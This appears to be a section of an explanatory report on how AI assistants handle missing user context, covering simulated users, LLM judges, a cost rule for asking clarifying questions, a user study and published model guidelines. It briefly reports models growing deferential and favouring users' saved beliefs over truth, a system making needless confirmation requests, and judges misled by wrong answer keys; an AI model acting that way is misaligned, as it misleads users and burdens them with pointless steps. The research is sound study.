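Results also vary with the model that plays the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shopping tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate was 67% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

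People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria also did 18 of the tasks. Among 18- to 34-year-olds, the agent's success rate with simulated customers differed from its rate with speakers of standard American English by an average of 13 points. The difference was 19 points for speakers of African American English and for Indian participants. A simulator that represents some groups less well could distort comparisons of how assistants serve people in different countries.

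Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. Fixed scripts like those in the worked example don't need a simulator, but a scripted user can't react to what the assistant writes.

### Marking the answers

A program could check a deadline by searching each reply for "31 October", but it would also accept a reply that listed every country's deadline and left Aoife to choose. Automatic checks can also be too strict. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged that 71% of the conversations τ-bench had marked as failures were successful. Researchers therefore often have another language model judge the replies.

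A person or model judging a reply needs to know the user's situation. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) studied requests that leave out important details, such as "Is coffee good for you?" It added invented follow-up questions and answers that supplied such details, for example that the user has high blood pressure. People and models then chose between pairs of replies, with or without these details.

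The details raised judges' agreement with one another by 3 to 11 percentage points for models and 3 to 9 for people, though only the largest increase among people was statistically significant. They could also reverse a result. The model judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash's replies to GPT-4o's by 53% to 39% without the details, but preferred GPT-4o's by 54% to 46% when given them, although neither model had seen the details before replying. People still preferred Gemini's replies in that case, and switched to GPT-4o's only when both models had also received the details before replying.

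Malaviya and colleagues used the same approach to look for defaults. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's ordinary replies suited different kinds of user, and the ratings were higher for people from Western cultures and people with higher incomes. However, the correlation between Gemini's ratings and human ratings was only 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, on 25 questions each. If Gemini had Western defaults of its own, they could have affected the result.

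Giving a judge the right answer doesn't always solve this problem. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models answer keys with the correct answers replaced by wrong ones, and had the models mark replies according to the key. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement matched the judge's own answer, which suggests that the judges could follow a key but relied on their own answers when the two conflicted.

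A judge that associates tax returns with 15 April could similarly mark Aoife's correct date as wrong. The problem would probably be smaller than in this experiment, because the Irish date in the answer key would be true and many judges would have learned it.

Using several judges helps less than it might seem to, because they often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

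effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.206, so the panel was worth

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 judges

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes.

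Agreement between judge models is limited evidence that they are free of the default being tested. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their evaluation with GPT-5-mini as the judge instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two sets of scores for American bias had a correlation of 0.99. The result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one judge, but two judges with the same American default could also agree.

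Hossain and colleagues suggest checking judges against a small set of examples with trusted labels. For the Dublin test, that set should include replies that give the Irish date, the American date or both, because overall accuracy can hide a bias towards one country. In the worked example, a judge that graded 95% of the 300 answers after nine turns correctly would make 15 mistakes. If all 15 were accepting the American date for Dublin users, the measured drift rate for those users would be 15% instead of 30%.

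## When should an assistant ask, assume or state its assumption?

An assistant should ask about a user's situation when a wrong guess is likely and harmful enough to justify the trouble of a question. If its guess is probably right but a mistake would be serious, it can answer and state the assumption. If a mistake would be trivial, it can assume without saying so. Questions can also make people less careful. In a 2026 experiment, people who had answered an assistant's questions spent less time checking its advice and accepted more of it, including its mistakes.

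### A rule for deciding

Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's assumption is wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong answer to the user, and *q* the cost of a question, including the time it takes to read and answer. An assistant that assumes silently has an expected cost of *p* × *C*. An assistant that asks has a cost of *q*, provided that the user's reply settles the matter. It should therefore ask when

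*p* × *C* > *q*

The assistant can also answer and name its assumption, as in "In the United States, it's 15 April." The expected cost is then

*s* + *p* × [*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *C*]

Here *s* is the effort of reading the extra words, *d* is the chance that a user in another country notices and corrects the assumption, and *r* is the effort of correcting it.

Suppose that a question or a correction costs half a minute, the extra words cost three seconds (0.05 minutes), and 90% of users notice a wrong assumption when the assistant names it. With these invented numbers, the expected costs in minutes are:

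| Request | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong answer | Assume silently | Ask | Name the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pancake recipe, with no sign of the user's preferred units | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A tax deadline, with no sign of the user's country | 40% | 600 | 240 | 0.5 | 24.2 |
| A tax deadline, with strong clues to the country | 0.5% | 600 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

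The assistant should assume the recipe's units without saying so, because a cook who sees cups instead of grams can ask for a conversion. It should ask which country the user is in before giving a tax deadline if it has no clues, since a late return could lead to ten hours' worth of penalties and paperwork. When the clues are strong, stating the assumed country is slightly less of a burden on the user than asking.

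For the tax question, asking is best when the chance of a wrong guess exceeds about 0.7%. But this threshold depends heavily on how many users notice a wrong assumption. If all of them did, stating the assumed country would take only 0.25 minutes on average, half as long as asking, even with a 40% chance of being wrong.

A mistake also harms some users more than others. Someone in Leeds who believed the American tax deadline of 15 April would miss the British one in January, while Aoife would only file her Irish return months early. An assistant that doesn't know the user's country has to average the harm over the possible countries.

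One answer can also apply to many later questions. Asking about units isn't worthwhile for one recipe, but over ten recipes, silent assumptions would waste an expected 1.5 minutes, while asking once would take half a minute. Asking saves this time only if the assistant keeps track of the answer.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule is a simple case of the value of information, an idea that statisticians and decision theorists developed in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1999, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz applied similar reasoning to software that can take the initiative. His analysis, which *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats as a classic case, compares the expected benefits of doing nothing, starting a dialogue and acting automatically. Horvitz and Tim Paek also used decision theory to study grounding, in a 1999 paper on misunderstanding and in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*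 (2000).

The general version compares the best response available now with the best response after each possible answer:

net value of a question = expected value of responding after the answer − expected value of responding now − cost of asking

A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the assistant does. An assistant with no information about where Aoife lives still has no reason to ask her when she wants to turn an invoice into a PDF.

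*Value of Information* (2026) applies this formula to language models. The model lists several things the user might mean and estimates how a user with each meaning would answer a possible question. It asks the question with the highest net value, or responds at once if no question has a positive net value. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) penalizes messages by word count. The penalty is zero up to a set length, then rises steadily to 1 at twice that length. If the limit were 20 words, a 30-word question would have a penalty of 0.5.

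People may reason in a similar way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that when people are uncertain, they ask a clarifying question if their best available action could turn out much worse than the one they would choose if they knew everything relevant.

The rule can't help an assistant that doesn't realise a fact is missing. *The Severance Problem* (2026) tested whether models could identify unknown personal circumstances that might matter to a request. Every model tested identified fewer of these gaps when it had a memory of the user. The rate of hallucination, or invented information, also rose with memory, from 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%. Knowing some things about a user may make a model less likely to look for what it doesn't know. The paper's remedy is to give the model a list of the kinds of personal information it might lack, such as where the user lives.

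### What answering questions does to people

*Is That Clear?* tested how clarifying questions affect the people who answer them. The 180 participants, recruited online, were adults whose first language was English, and most used AI tools at least weekly. Each worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as renting a flat, buying a car or choosing a smart lock. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a matter of preference. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to fit it themselves or have someone do it.

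Half of the participants received advice immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the advice followed their answers. Everyone received one piece of sound advice and two that each broke a requirement. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that someone could fit themselves, as they wished, but that would take two weeks to arrive. The researchers had prepared all the advice in advance, so asking questions could not reduce the number of mistakes.

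| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the advice | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Sound advice accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty advice accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty advice where the participant pointed out the mistake | 38% | 30% | No |
| Felt the assistant understood their needs, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
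| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |

Participants who answered questions were also more satisfied, though they did not report significantly more trust in the assistant. They overlooked more mistakes in the parts it had asked about, accepting 60% of the faulty advice when the mistake was there and 43% when it was elsewhere.

These results support the concern that questions make people feel understood and check less, but they don't show that feeling understood caused people to check less. The researchers measured that feeling only after participants had made all three decisions. Advice that follows a person's preferences also gives them less to change, and requests based on preference fell from 19% to 11%. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of receiving more personal advice.

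Participants accepted sound advice more often than faulty advice, by 24 percentage points with questions and 22 without, so the questions did not clearly make them worse at telling good advice from bad. The questions seem to have made them more accepting in general. The decisions were hypothetical, and people might check more carefully if their own money were at stake.

The experiment measured a drawback of asking questions but left out the main benefit, because it kept the number of wrong answers the same whether or not the assistant asked. An assistant that asks Aoife where she lives should give her fewer wrong deadlines. If questions lead people to accept 52% of wrong answers instead of 39%, people will still accept fewer wrong answers overall as long as the questions prevent more than a quarter of the assistant's mistakes. Asking which country a user lives in could easily do that when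 the assistant would otherwise guess, but asking how formal the reply should be would not.

A smaller pilot study is more worrying for Aoife. Each of its 21 participants saw one answer that broke a stated requirement and one with a factual error that contradicted its source. Six spotted the broken requirement, but only one spotted the factual error. A wrong tax deadline is a factual error, and Aoife would have to look outside the answer to find it.

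In the main experiment, participants who later said they had noticed the specific mistake kept the faulty part 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected a problem. This suggests that telling users "this is the American deadline" may protect them better than warning them that rules vary, although the experiment tested neither.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

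OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The original list of default behaviours, in *Introducing the Model Spec*, included asking clarifying questions when necessary. By October 2025, the *Model Spec* (2025) had a fuller rule that gave stating assumptions equal prominence. It tells the assistant to "weigh the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user", which is close to the formula above. Under this rule, the assistant should first try to fill gaps from context or trusted sources, and ask only if it is still uncertain.

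In OpenAI's examples, if a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, say so, and offer to help with another Rochester. Asking whether the user means New York or Minnesota counts as a mistake. If a user asks for the Giants' roster, however, a wrong guess would presumably produce a whole list of the wrong players, so the assistant should ask which team they mean unless its memory of the user already indicates one.

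The Rochester example also defaults to the United States, since it names two American cities and leaves out the Rochester in England. A user in England would at least learn which city the answer was about. This part of the document has no example about a country's laws, and it gives no figure for how likely or serious a mistake must be to justify a question.

The same document says that when it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the assistant should lean towards treating earlier instructions as still relevant, but consider how much time has passed. Before a sensitive or irreversible action, the assistant should explain what it will do and ask for confirmation if the request doesn't clearly imply that action. OpenAI warns that too many confirmations for trivial steps could teach users to approve everything automatically.

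OpenAI has since revised these rules twice. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the revision of 18 August 2026 clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a question that assumes the wrong deadline. In the same notes, OpenAI promotes GPT-5.4 as needing "less back and forth". That model can show its plan before it finishes a reply, which is another way of stating assumptions and lets the user redirect it.

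In the current version of *Claude's Constitution*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". They also list asking more questions than a simple task needs as a habit that makes Claude annoying. The passage doesn't define genuine ambiguity. A question about a tax deadline, for example, is clear to the person asking it and ambiguous only to a reader who notices that deadlines differ between countries.

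Claude's system prompts lean further towards assuming, as they favour addressing an ambiguous question before asking for clarification. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publish the system prompts for its chat products. Outsiders therefore can't compare the instructions other companies give their assistants. Google and DuckDuckGo describe some of the location information their services use, but those descriptions don't show when an assistant will act on it without asking.

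All of these documents describe intended behavior. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, and tests have found that models from several companies rarely ask questions even when a request omits essential details.

### When personal details don't belong

An assistant can also make an answer worse by using what it knows about someone. Suppose Aoife asks for a birthday poem for her sister and gets a verse about bookkeeping in Dublin. Researchers call this over-personalisation, and several groups studied it in 2026.

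*OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieved notes about users even when the notes were irrelevant to the request. Models then gave these notes too much weight, and their answers became less varied and more deferential. Even commercial models did worse when the researchers planted misleading memories. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) also found the problem widespread. In its example, an assistant recommends fast music because the user normally likes it, although it doesn't suit what the user needs at the moment.

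Assistants often receive their notes about a user as one long list. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested grouping the notes by area of life on seven models, without changing the notes or the models. The best arrangement reduced the use of details from the wrong area by an average of 8.8% and kept the answers as useful, but most of the unwanted details still got through.

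Hannoon and colleagues also studied whether saved beliefs made models more likely to agree with a user than to give a truthful answer. This matters for facts as well as opinions. If Aoife's notes record that she thinks her return is due in April, the assistant should not treat her belief as evidence of the deadline.

People may disagree about how personal an answer should be, so *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collects users' preferences between replies that use their memories in different ways. These preferences don't show whether a reply is accurate, since a user may enjoy one that repeats a mistaken belief.

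Collecting facts about a user also creates a privacy risk, because the assistant could later reveal them. The *Model Spec* describes an American who gives their income and social security number while asking about a tax credit. The assistant finds a website that offers an instant check if it puts both in the web address. It should keep looking for a legitimate source, because visiting that address could expose the number. Similarly, an assistant can search for the Irish deadline without including Aoife's name or income.

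Companies can also limit what assistants remember. Claude's memory leaves out health and beliefs unless the user opts in, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). This protects users, but someone who once mentioned a pregnancy may have to mention it again when asking about medicines. The assistant could ask about pregnancy when it affects the answer, or give advice for both cases so that the user doesn't have to disclose it.

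It also helps to ask for only as much detail as the answer needs. For example, the assistant can find Aoife's tax deadline from her country, without her address. Asking for her country is also safer than inferring it from her name, which could lead to a stereotyped answer. Veselovsky and colleagues found that even stating the correct country can make stories more stereotyped, so the assistant should use it only where it matters.

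### More questions or better defaults?

An assistant has the strongest reason to ask more often when users can't recognise a wrong answer, because avoiding a serious mistake matters more than half a minute of inconvenience. Some people also like being asked. In *PAIR* (2026), a study of an assistant that responds to people's emotions, 14 participants valued its clarifying and follow-up questions. One said the assistant had a good grasp of the situation after three or four exchanges. But how well people felt understood had little to do with how accurately the system estimated their emotions, so their approval is not evidence that the questions improved its understanding.

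Supporters of sensible defaults can reply that the details of many requests hardly matter, and that even a short question would delay every answer. A user who dislikes an assumption can correct it. The assistant may also be able to find the missing fact itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats a person's attention as a limited resource shared among several tasks, so an agent that searches for one missing detail leaves the person free to help with another. Sun and He's system for catching outdated facts lacked such restraint and made many needless requests for confirmation.

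Much of this disagreement depends on whether users notice a wrong assumption. They will notice if a recipe wrongly assumes they measure in cups, but they may not notice that a tax deadline is for the wrong country unless the assistant names the country. No experiment described here measures how many would notice even then. Until one does, an assistant with no idea where a user lives has good reason to ask before giving a single date. In the same reply, it can give the dates for a few likely countries and ask which one applies. The *Model Spec* similarly recommends combining questions with preliminary work where possible.

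Aoife has already said that she lives in Dublin, so asking her again would waste her time. But naming the country in the answer would help, because the assistant may have lost track of where she lives without detecting any uncertainty. "Your American tax return is due on 15 April" would be just as wrong as the answer she received, but she could see the mistake at once.
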